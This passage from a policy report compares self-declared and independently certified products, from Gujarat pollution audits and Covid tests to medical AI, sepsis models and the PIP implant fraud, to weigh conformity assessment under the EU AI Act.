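Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can still invent readings. If colleges back-check auditors but plants still choose them, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment alone also fails if the fee does not cover the cost of sampling.

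The evidence on the separate parts of the reform is weaker. When auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed group relative to the ordinary group. This is consistent with the bonuses making auditors more truthful, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors in the ordinary system also seemed to report more accurately after a back-checker visited one of their plants.

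The Gujarat trial showed that licensed outside auditors, working under rules that looked strict, could be wrong about compliance in more than a quarter of readings, and that a different set of incentives removed most of the error. It does not show that having someone other than the provider pay the auditor, a popular proposal for AI, would work alone. The trial also had no group of plants that assessed themselves, so it did not test whether an ordinary paid auditor is better than none.

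### From pollutants to AI systems

A pollutant has a unit, a legal limit and a standard sampling method, so two honest testers should get roughly the same answer. Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way. If our recruitment company reports its ranking tool's error rates for men and women on a particular set of applications, a second tester can run the same version on the same records and compare the numbers. In this respect software is easier to back-check than a chimney, because a chimney's emissions change between visits.

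Indian law had settled which pollutants to measure and how much was too much before any audit began. The provider of a hiring tool, by contrast, largely chooses the measure, so a back-check would confirm a flattering figure as long as it was accurate. Back-checks are also of little use for assessing a quality management system or the adequacy of human oversight, where there is no number to compare.

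The trial is therefore most relevant to specific, repeatable tests. An AI regulator could copy the method fairly directly for those tests by sending a random fifth of the results to a second laboratory. Duflo and colleagues warn against copying all the details. They suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, as in financial auditing. Auditors of complex AI systems probably need that time too.

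Notified bodies under the AI Act, like auditors in Gujarat's ordinary system, depend for business on the companies they examine, although they must share refusals, which limits companies' ability to shop around. But the Gujarat regulator cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial, and AI regulators are unlikely to be that severe.

### Bias without dishonesty

Many auditors who favour their clients may not realise they are doing so, unlike an auditor who knowingly makes up a reading. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people can set a client's interests aside when they try.

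The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five accounting cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying a stake. The auditors working for the company accepted its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest and the cases were hypothetical, but it appeared even though no client was paying the auditors and they had good reason to be careful. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

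In the second experiment, 112 members of the public bargained over the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. All of them read the same file. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Paying the advisers a flat fee, so that they gained nothing from their client's success, made no significant difference. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts'.

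These advisers could earn a bonus for accuracy, but their estimates still erred in their client's favor. The bonus was only $3, however, and no adviser risked a fine or their career. The advisers had also just argued for one side in public, which an auditor is not supposed to do, and some may have stuck to their figure to seem consistent. In the third experiment, advisers were paid a flat fee and the same bias appeared, but getting to know the client personally did not make it significantly stronger.

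If much of the bias is unconscious, heavier penalties for lying will work less well than the economic models predict, because people will not think they are lying. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for professionals' failure to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Self-assessment seems at least as vulnerable to this as outside auditing. The engineer who signs off the ranking tool may have spent two years building it, and would have to be unusually detached to read an ambiguous test result as a stranger would.

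Rewards for accuracy seem to have helped in Gujarat but did not eliminate the bias in the laboratory, most likely because the tasks differed. A pollution auditor who wants to be accurate only has to take the sample and write down the result, but valuing a company takes judgement, which a client's interests can bias. Assessing an AI system involves both measurement and judgement. A provider that wants to be accurate can report its error rates correctly and still be far too generous about whether they are acceptable.

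### Who pays and who visits

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers around the world. The audits checked whether suppliers were following a code of conduct. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when the audit team had less experience or training, was all male, or had visited that supplier before.

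Nobody assigned these auditors at random or counted the violations they missed. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest, and a returning team may find less because the supplier fixed the problems found on the first visit. The result on payment still agrees with the one from Gujarat, which came from a very different kind of audit. The results on training and team composition suggest that a certificate depends partly on which auditors came, and a buyer cannot tell this from the certificate.

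### What labels do to trust

An inflated certificate misleads people only if they believe it. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, chosen to match the population by age and sex. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison) and rated both from 0 to 100. Participants were then introduced to a real label, the Digital Trust Label, and rated both uses again as if the AI had earned it.

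| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The same people gave both sets of ratings, and many will have guessed what the researchers were looking for, so the true effect may be smaller. The foundation behind the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey but had no part in its design or analysis.

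The label has 35 criteria, covering security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". In separate interviews, some of the 12 participants noticed that it did not show how often the AI was right, and worried that it could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 found that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. A job applicant could easily take that phrase to mean that the tool ranks people accurately.

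De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used a better design, randomly assigning who saw a label in three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 participants. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job through an AI system called MyJob. The label raised their intention to use it by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale in the first and by more than 2 points in the second. Most of these participants were young people recruited through social media and direct messages. In the third experiment, with a sample resembling the British population, the gain was 0.55 points, and it was no larger for high-stakes systems than for low-stakes ones.

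The second experiment also compared a plain label with one that listed seven general requirements for trustworthy AI. The longer label raised belief in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points, although the list contained no test results and nothing specific to MyJob. Safety-washing with true statements would work very similarly, by increasing people's trust while giving them almost no more evidence.

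In the third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system judged an unlabelled one less competent. Lizzeri's certifier profits from this kind of suspicion. The effect may be weaker in real markets, because the experimenters told people that the second system had no label, whereas a vendor would not mention that it lacked one.

Labels do not always increase trust, and their wording may matter little. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" had almost no effect on attitudes, except that people were more likely to think the AI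 cared about their wellbeing.

All these studies measured what people thought of a label, and none showed that anyone was misled. If a competent auditor really has examined MyJob, applicants are right to trust it more.

### Self-awarded and independent labels

People say they care who awards a label. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should do it, 49% of participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Opinions were more divided in the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025). One person wanted a central body so that companies could not invent their own labels. Another was relaxed about who did the certifying, saying "The main thing is that the end result is correct".

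People who prefer labels from certain issuers may still not notice who issued the one in front of them. Neither Scharowski and colleagues nor de Almeida and colleagues showed anyone a self-awarded label, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have raised trust just as much. The finding that trust depends on the issuer gives some hope that people would discount a label a company gave itself, if they realised it had done so. To realise this from a CE marking, they would have to know what a missing identification number means, and it seems unlikely that many do.

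The participants also mostly imagined themselves as applicants or ordinary users, but the customers for hiring tools are employers. A more useful experiment would give employers the same brochure with either the provider's own declaration or an outside laboratory's certificate, and ask who had tested the tool.

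## Independent tests of medical products their makers had vouched for

The surest way to find out whether companies' own declarations are true is to test the products. Nobody can do that yet for declarations under the AI Act, because no provider has had to make one. But makers of medical products have signed their own declarations since the 1990s, and independent laboratories and hospitals have tested how well some of those products work.

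### Which medical products need an outside check

EU law sorts medical devices by risk into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a class I device, such as a wheelchair or a simple bandage, normally acts alone in assessing it, signing the declaration and affixing the CE marking. For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body takes part in the assessment.

Laboratory tests, which analyse samples taken from the body, have separate rules. Under the old EU directive, makers could declare most of them compliant without an outside check, even if a wrong result could do serious harm. Notified bodies examined only home tests and those on a short list, such as tests for HIV.

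Two newer regulations from 2017 reduced self-declaration. The one for devices replaced the old rules on 26 May 2021, according to the European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations*, and the one for laboratory tests followed a year later. The Commission estimated in 2021 that the share of laboratory tests needing a notified body would rise from about 8% to about 80%. Lawmakers have since extended the transition periods several times, so many older products have stayed on sale under the old rules.

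The EU also reduced self-declaration for medical software, a few years before it chose self-declaration for most high-risk AI. Many medical apps used to be in class I. Rule 11 of the device regulation now puts software in class IIa or higher if it supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that this leaves virtually no medical software in class I.

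### The proposed reform

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying both regulations, mainly arguing that outside checks can also have downsides for patients. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, describes shortages and withdrawals of critical devices after the stricter rules took effect. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reports complaints that recertification costs lead manufacturers to discontinue highly specialised devices that no other company can replace.

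The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its version on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, that version largely keeps the Commission's text. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027 and must then agree a final text with the national governments. In June those governments broadly supported the plan, but several worried about the combined effect of so many simplifications.

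Lawyers disagree about what the new Rule 11 would do. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects it to put some software in a lower class, where no notified body is needed. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above, and says the proposal does not change the classes for laboratory tests. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the aim was to match class to clinical risk and to avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients.

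The disagreement probably comes from the wording. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, a position paper from a trade association whose members make such products, objects that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. The maker is the first to decide which class its product belongs to, so a maker that reads "inform" generously could conclude that it doesn't need a notified body, much as a provider under the AI Act can conclude that its system isn't high-risk.

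The proposal would also limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, to avoid overlapping rules. In its *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026), the European doctors' organisation CPME asks lawmakers to keep the Act's current regime for these products. The German TÜV-Verband warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could endanger patients. It has a commercial interest in this argument because it represents companies that sell such checks.

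### 122 Covid tests

The closest thing to a direct test of self-declaration comes from the Covid pandemic. Hundreds of brands of rapid antigen tests, which check a nose or throat swab for proteins of the virus, reached the European market. For tests meant for professional use, the maker alone decided whether its product complied. German government laboratories then tried many of these tests on the same samples.

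In *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests* (Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues, 2021), the laboratories pooled swab material from infected people into 50 samples, each from up to ten swabs. They measured the amount of virus in each sample by PCR, which copies genetic material until there is enough to detect. The more virus a sample contains, the fewer rounds of copying it needs. Depending on the version of the sample set, 17 or 18 of the 50 samples needed 25 rounds or fewer. These strong samples held roughly a million or more copies of the viral genome per millilitre, about the level at which people are likely to be infectious.

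To pass, a test had to detect at least 75% of the strong samples. Two technicians read each result independently. When they disagreed, the laboratory counted the result as a detection, which favoured the manufacturer. Of the 122 tests, 96 passed and 26 failed.

| | 96 tests that passed | 26 tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong samples detected | 76% to 100% | 0% to 67% |
| All 50 samples detected | 28% to 86% | 0% to 24% |

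Fifty-eight tests detected every strong sample, and four scored zero. Two of those four detected nothing. *Author's correction for Euro Surveill. 2021;26(44)* (2022) explains that the other two reacted to every sample, including the ones with no virus. They would therefore have given every healthy person a false positive result. All four had a CE marking.

Nearly all the manufacturers stated in their instructions that their test detected more than 90% of infections confirmed by PCR. The strong samples are a fairer check on that figure than the whole panel (the bottom row of the table), because the laboratories deliberately included many weak samples and even the best product detected only 86% of the panel. A test that truly detects 90% of strong samples would still fail by chance between 2% and 3% of the time. If all 122 tests had been that good, about three would have failed, but 26 did.

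Scheiblauer and colleagues think the manufacturers may have got their figures by choosing specimens with a lot of virus or by testing very few specimens. If so, many of the claims were accurate reports of unrepresentative studies, which would fit the definition of safety-washing even if nobody made up any figures.

Two companies each sold one test that passed and one that failed. One Joinstar test detected all the strong samples, while another was one of the two tests that reacted to everything. Nal von minden sold one test that detected 83% of the strong samples and one that detected 35%. An auditor who examined only a company's procedures could not have told a customer which of its two tests to buy. A certificate for an AI management system has the same limit.

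The laboratories tested the products on samples rather than on patients, and tested only one batch of most products. But *Clinical Performance of Three Commercial SARS‐CoV‐2 Rapid Antigen Tests for Community-Dwelling Individuals*, a field study, ranked three brands in the same order as the German panel did. RapiGEN's test, which had failed in Germany, detected 46% of infections. CerTest's, which had also failed, detected 64%, and SD Biosensor's, which had passed, detected 79%.

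### What the failures say about self-declaration

The 21% failure rate comes from products that the laboratories chose from a list the German government used to decide which Covid tests it would pay for, so it does not describe all Covid tests, let alone all self-declared laboratory tests. To get on the list, a manufacturer had to document that its test detected more than 80% of patients with recent symptoms and gave correct negative results for more than 97% of healthy people. The makers of the failed products had therefore already claimed to meet a numerical standard, and products whose makers never applied may well have been worse. However, these companies were selling a new kind of product in an emergency, and the failure rate would probably be lower in a mature market.

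There was also no comparison group of similar tests that a notified body had approved. The EU had set no minimum sensitivity at the time, so a notified body would have had no official number to apply either. Notified bodies also work largely from the manufacturer's documents, so one might have accepted a tidy report of a study on hand-picked specimens. In Germany, a laboratory that did not depend on the manufacturers for business exposed the bad tests by measuring the products itself.

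The study therefore supports the second premise of the case against self-assessment more strongly than the third. Buyers could not have told a test that worked from one that detected nothing, because the boxes carried the same marking and similar claims, but this doesn't mean that a notified body would have told them apart.

Germany got better tests without banning self-declaration, by removing tests that failed from the list of those the state would pay for. This kind of checking can also be fairly quick. *Rapid comparative evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care antigen tests* (Denzler, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding poor products using reference samples with high, medium and low amounts of virus. A large buyer of AI hiring tools, such as a government, could similarly run every vendor's tool on the same set of applications and buy only those that pass.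 It would first have to decide what counts as a correct ranking, which is harder than deciding whether a sample contains a virus.

Evidence on ordinary consumer goods suggests a similar pattern. In the 2010s, a trade association of testing and certification companies, now part of TIC Council, surveyed household electrical products. It reported safety-critical faults in about one in six self-declared products and in fewer than one in a hundred of those certified by an outside body. The association's members sell certification, so they gain from a large gap. Even if the numbers are right, careful manufacturers may be more likely to pay for certification, and their products would have been safer anyway. The Gujarat pollution audits dealt with this problem through random assignment, which the survey lacked.

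### The published evidence for medical AI

Medical AI as a whole has no equivalent of the German panel, but researchers have checked how much evidence buyers can read. In 2020, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked AI products that analyse medical images and found none for 64 of them (*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 2021). Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues repeated the search for 173 products on sale in March 2023 (*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 2025).

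| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the review | 100 | 173 |
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence of effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs | 18% | 31% |
| Newly found papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |

Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with at least one paper rose from 39% to 81%, so some companies published only after they had started selling. A third of all products on the market in 2023 still had no paper.

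Most of the papers measured how well the software performed on its own, such as how many tumours it found in a set of old scans. These measurements don't show whether the software helps, because a radiologist may ignore a correct alert or trust a wrong one. Only 16% of the newer papers followed patients forward in time under a plan fixed in advance.

Antonissen and colleagues counted a paper as independent after checking its authors, funding and declared interests. By that standard, vendors had some part in 55% of the newer papers. The independent share fell from 49% to 45%, a drop small enough to be chance. A vendor's involvement doesn't make a result wrong, and engineers who know the product can prevent mistakes in testing it. But the vendor may also influence which hospitals' scans are used and which results are submitted to a journal. Because the percentages are shares of papers, a hospital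 can't use them to find out whether the product it is considering has been studied independently.

A lack of published papers is weak evidence that a product is bad. A company needs clinical evidence to get a CE marking under the newer regulation, but that evidence isn't public, so a product with no publications may have a thorough file that only its notified body has read. The review can establish that buyers often have to take the quality of the evidence on trust, even when an outsider has examined the product.

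Products in a higher class gave similar results. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 AI products in class IIb, which requires a notified body's involvement, and scored what their vendors had made public about matters such as training data and known limitations. The median product got 29% of the possible points, and the best got 61%. These scores measure openness, and a vendor that discloses little can still sell accurate software. A notified body's approval also does not guarantee that a product is sound. One had certified the maker of the PIP breast implants, which turned out to contain industrial silicone.

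Stricter outside checks may also have kept some products off the market. New CE-marked radiology AI products fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021, the year the device regulation took effect, and to 4 in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues attribute the fall to the regulation's added cost and complexity and to investors losing interest in a crowded market. Some vendors probably also hurried to get certified in 2020 under the old rules. These figures don't show how many of the missing products would have been useful.

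### Epic's sepsis model

A vendor's figures may be far from what a hospital finds, as with one widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American company whose software manages patient records in many hospitals, sells the model, which scores patients every few minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. The US drug and device regulator had not approved it, so hospitals had to rely on Epic's figures and any tests they ran themselves.

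Epic's internal documents reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This number is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Andrew Wong and colleagues ran the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

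At the alert level examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Of the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis, it caught 843 and missed 1,709. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already begun to treat most of the patients it caught, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. Different definitions of sepsis and its onset may also explain part of the gap. The study covered only one hospital, and the model might do better elsewhere. Still, many hospitals had bought the product partly because of the higher figures. The dispute also shows how much a vendor gains by choosing its own measure.

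In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, the medical news site STAT reported. This may well make the model more accurate, but hospitals no longer all use the same version, so a good result at one is weaker evidence of how it will perform at the next. An outside assessment before sale would have the same limitation, because the product would change at each hospital after it was assessed.

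A later study at Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Fahad Kamran and colleagues, 2024), found that the original model was much less accurate when judged only on predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. On those predictions, it did little or no better than chance. Some of its apparent accuracy came from information that existed because a doctor was already worried. A vendor can truthfully report a high accuracy figure for such a model, and a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will confirm it.

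Another vendor besides Epic has had its figures questioned. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with the company over accuracy claims for its hospital AI.

### A symptom checker in the lowest class

Babylon, a London company, ran a chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms, suggested possible causes and advised whether to see a doctor. The chatbot was a class I device, so Babylon itself declared that it complied with the regulations. The company went further in public. At an event in June 2018, it announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions of the kind that British general practitioners must answer to qualify, and compared this with an average pass mark of 72%.

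Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong (2018) reviewed the company's supporting study in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. They found no convincing evidence that the chatbot would do better than doctors in any realistic situation, and thought it might do significantly worse. One reason was that doctors had typed in the symptoms during the tests, whereas a frightened patient may not know which details matter.

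David Watkins, a cancer specialist, had meanwhile been publishing examples in which the chatbot seemed to miss warning signs of serious illness. In 2020 Babylon called him a troll and said that only 20 of his roughly 2,400 tests had revealed genuine errors. That would be an error rate of less than 1%, but we can't infer from either side's number how often the chatbot failed real users, because Watkins was looking for dangerous mistakes rather than running typical consultations, and Babylon decided for itself which mistakes were genuine. The British device regulator, the MHRA, later wrote to Watkins that it shared his concerns.

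Babylon's British business went into administration in 2023 because it ran out of money, not because a regulator had ruled against the chatbot. The case is therefore better evidence about incentives than about accuracy. The company could describe its product one way to place it in the lowest risk class and far more ambitiously to attract patients and investors, and no outsider had to check that the two descriptions matched before the product went on sale.

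In the EU, Rule 11 would now very probably put a product like this in class IIa or above. Great Britain has kept the older approach. Regulations from 2002 still govern devices there, although the government plans to add requirements that makers must meet before sale (UK government, 2026).

### AI scribes in the NHS

AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on buying them. A tool that only transcribes speech may not count as a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably does. NHS England told buyers to expect such products to have at least class I registration, along with evidence on clinical safety and data protection.

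Two months later, Sky News reported on a letter from Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, to NHS organisations. He warned that staff were widely using scribes that did not comply with the guidance and that many vendors approaching the NHS had not met basic standards. He told organisations not to use non-compliant products.

Non-compliant products spread in this case even though the buyers were large, had specialist staff and could have asked for the documents. The doctors who wanted to save time on their notes were often not the people responsible for checking the paperwork. Sophisticated buyers can protect a market from empty claims only if someone in the organisation reads the documents before the product is in use.

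NHS England's finding was about missing compliance. Whether a scribe is registered does not show how accurate its notes are, and even a registered one may leave out a drug allergy. In January 2026, NHS England responded with a national registry in which suppliers certify that they meet the requirements. The registry makes it easier for a hospital to see which suppliers have formally claimed to comply, and gives the NHS a basis for holding them to account if the claim is false. To learn how often each product makes mistakes, someone would have to play the same recorded consultations to all of them and compare the notes.

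## Case studies of outside certifiers that missed the problem

For more than twelve years, a notified body approved how Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made breast implants. For over seven of those years, PIP filled many of the implants with a silicone gel it had never declared. The notified body was licensed and experienced, and its auditors visited the factory repeatedly. Anyone who argues for outside checks has to explain why these failed.

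### How PIP got its gel past the auditors

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, for two tasks, which France's highest civil court described in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (Cour de cassation, 2023). The first was to assess the quality system under which PIP designed, made and inspected its implants. TÜV Rheinland approved this system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. The second was to examine the design file for PIP's silicone implant in 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into class III, the highest risk class. TÜV Rheinland certified the design.

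The design file listed the implants' filling as a gel made by NuSil, an approved supplier. Neither task required anyone to open a finished implant and analyse the filling. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the company's role as verifying the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products".

Criminal investigators established that PIP began using its own gel in October 2002. Employees hid the gel when they learned that an audit was coming, and PIP deleted purchases of it from its computer records. The batch files and manufacturing instructions given to the auditors described NuSil gel throughout. TÜV auditors inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to *Prothèses PIP*, an article in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

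But PIP did not falsify its records of NuSil purchases. Its purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought no NuSil gel, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. Those implants would have needed some six tonnes of gel, if a typical implant holds around 300 millilitres. The auditors checked the purchasing department in their visits from November 2004 onwards but did not act on the mismatch. Some of them told the criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

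TÜV Rheinland told the court that the comparison was harder than it sounds because auditors would have had to pick out one grade of gel among many raw materials, work out how much of it each product needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. This argument is fair for a year in which purchases were low, but much weaker for a year in which there were none. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

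Complaints from patients would not have exposed the fraud early. TÜV Rheinland argued that the reported rupture rate of PIP's implants was about 0.04% up to 2007, similar to other makes, and rose only at the end of 2009. TÜV's last inspection found nothing wrong. Two months later, on 16 and 17 March 2010, inspectors from the French health products agency visited the factory and found that PIP had used a different gel. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 had them removed. The courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence, Euronews (2021) reported.

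### Liability in the courts

PIP went into liquidation within two weeks of the inspection, so patients and distributors sued TÜV Rheinland. Courts have disagreed for more than a decade about what it owed them.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV Rheinland is liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | It is not liable |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | Notified bodies have no general duty to test products or visit unannounced, but must act on signs of non-compliance |
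| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturns the 2015 ruling and orders a retrial in Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in other claims | TÜV Rheinland is liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | It is liable for a limited period |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirms negligence in the second Aix case, but sends the question of damages to Lyon |

After the 2015 ruling, hundreds of women faced having to repay damages they had received, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

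The 2017 ruling came from a German patient's case. The EU Court held that a notified body does not generally have to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all steps needed to fulfil its duties. The Court added that a notified body's work is partly meant to protect patients, as Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) noted in summarising its own ruling. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim because nobody had shown that TÜV Rheinland had evidence of possible non-compliance.

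Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) explains that a proper check of PIP's purchasing records for materials would have revealed a mismatch that called for surprise visits, which would have exposed the hidden gel. The Cour de cassation accepted this reasoning in 2023 but overturned the award of damages. It found that the appeal court had contradicted itself by holding TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began and well before the November 2004 audit that should have uncovered it. The Paris court had limited liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

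The Cour de cassation ruled on the subject again in January and June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, it held that the certifier could be liable because it should have carried out inspections that could have revealed the defect.

TÜV Rheinland denies responsibility and points out that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud. That doesn't settle the civil claims, because an auditor can be both deceived and careless. One of the company's lawyers suggested that the claimants had made it a scapegoat because it is solvent. Solvency probably explains why they sued TÜV Rheinland and not PIP, which is bankrupt, but it doesn't affect whether the auditors should have noticed six tonnes of missing gel.

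The sums are large enough to matter to a certifier. The Aix court admitted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000, about €40 million in total. In a separate case in January 2024, a court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast* (2024). But the first appeal ruling against the company came almost eleven years after the inspectors found the gel, and a manager deciding how thoroughly to audit a client may not worry much about a judgment that far away.

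### The reforms after PIP

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. It also asked the bodies to test samples and to compare the quantity of critical raw materials with the number of finished products. A regulation that year introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states join a national authority in examining its notified body. A national authority acting alone might be lenient with a local company that brings in business from all over Europe.

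The 2017 device regulation turned much of this into binding law. Notified bodies must now visit unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of products or a sample from the production line. For class III devices, they must also test the essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the amount of material bought matches the number of devices made. Comparing those quantities at PIP would have exposed the fraud in 2004.

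There is little evidence that the reforms worked. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from around 80 to under 60 within about five years of the first reforms. Some of those that left were probably the weak ones the reforms aimed at, but some competent small bodies may have left because the stricter rules cost more to follow. Fewer bodies also meant longer queues for manufacturers, and providers of AI systems may face a similar shortage. Comparing how often certified devices turned out to be defective before and after the reforms would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

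The AI Act adopted only part of this. It requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits, but the audits need not be unannounced. A provider could show the examiner one version of its model and sell another, much as PIP did with its gel. If the customer runs the software itself, an examiner could easily catch this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the customer's copy with that of the version assessed. Catching it is harder when the system runs on the provider's servers, because the provider can replace the model overnight.

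### Journalists with fictitious implants

In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested notified bodies by asking them to approve an artificial hip that should have failed. The reporters posed as representatives of an invented manufacturer. Their file described a metal hip resembling a type that manufacturers had withdrawn because it released metal into patients' bodies. A notified body in Slovakia was satisfied with the design. Others that the reporters approached turned them down.

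In 2014, Dutch television journalist Jet Schouten presented the netting from a bag of mandarins as a mesh for supporting a woman's pelvic organs, with a file of documents to back the claim. Three notified bodies gave her encouraging answers. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists later retold the story in *Implant Files* (2018), its investigation of the medical device industry.

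No fictitious implant reached a patient or went through a complete assessment, and a notified body that was friendly at the first meeting might still have refused the certificate after a factory visit. The journalists also did not choose the bodies at random. We therefore cannot estimate from these tests what share of notified bodies would approve a dangerous product.

The refusals are less reassuring than they look, though, because a certificate from any notified body gives access to the whole EU market, and a manufacturer needs only one lenient examiner. If 75 out of 80 bodies are strict, a manufacturer can still go to one of the other five. The AI Act's requirement that notified bodies tell one another about refusals would help if the second body takes the first one's reasons seriously. It would not stop a manufacturer from asking around informally and applying only where it expects approval.

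### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe, an American company, sold websites a seal that vouched for their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, compared websites with and without the seal. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically visited hundreds of thousands of websites to find out which ones offered harmful downloads or sent spam to people who signed up.

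About 2.5% of all the websites in the study were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial websites. Visitors who trusted a website more because it had the seal were therefore mistaken on average, even though almost 95% of the certified websites were trustworthy.

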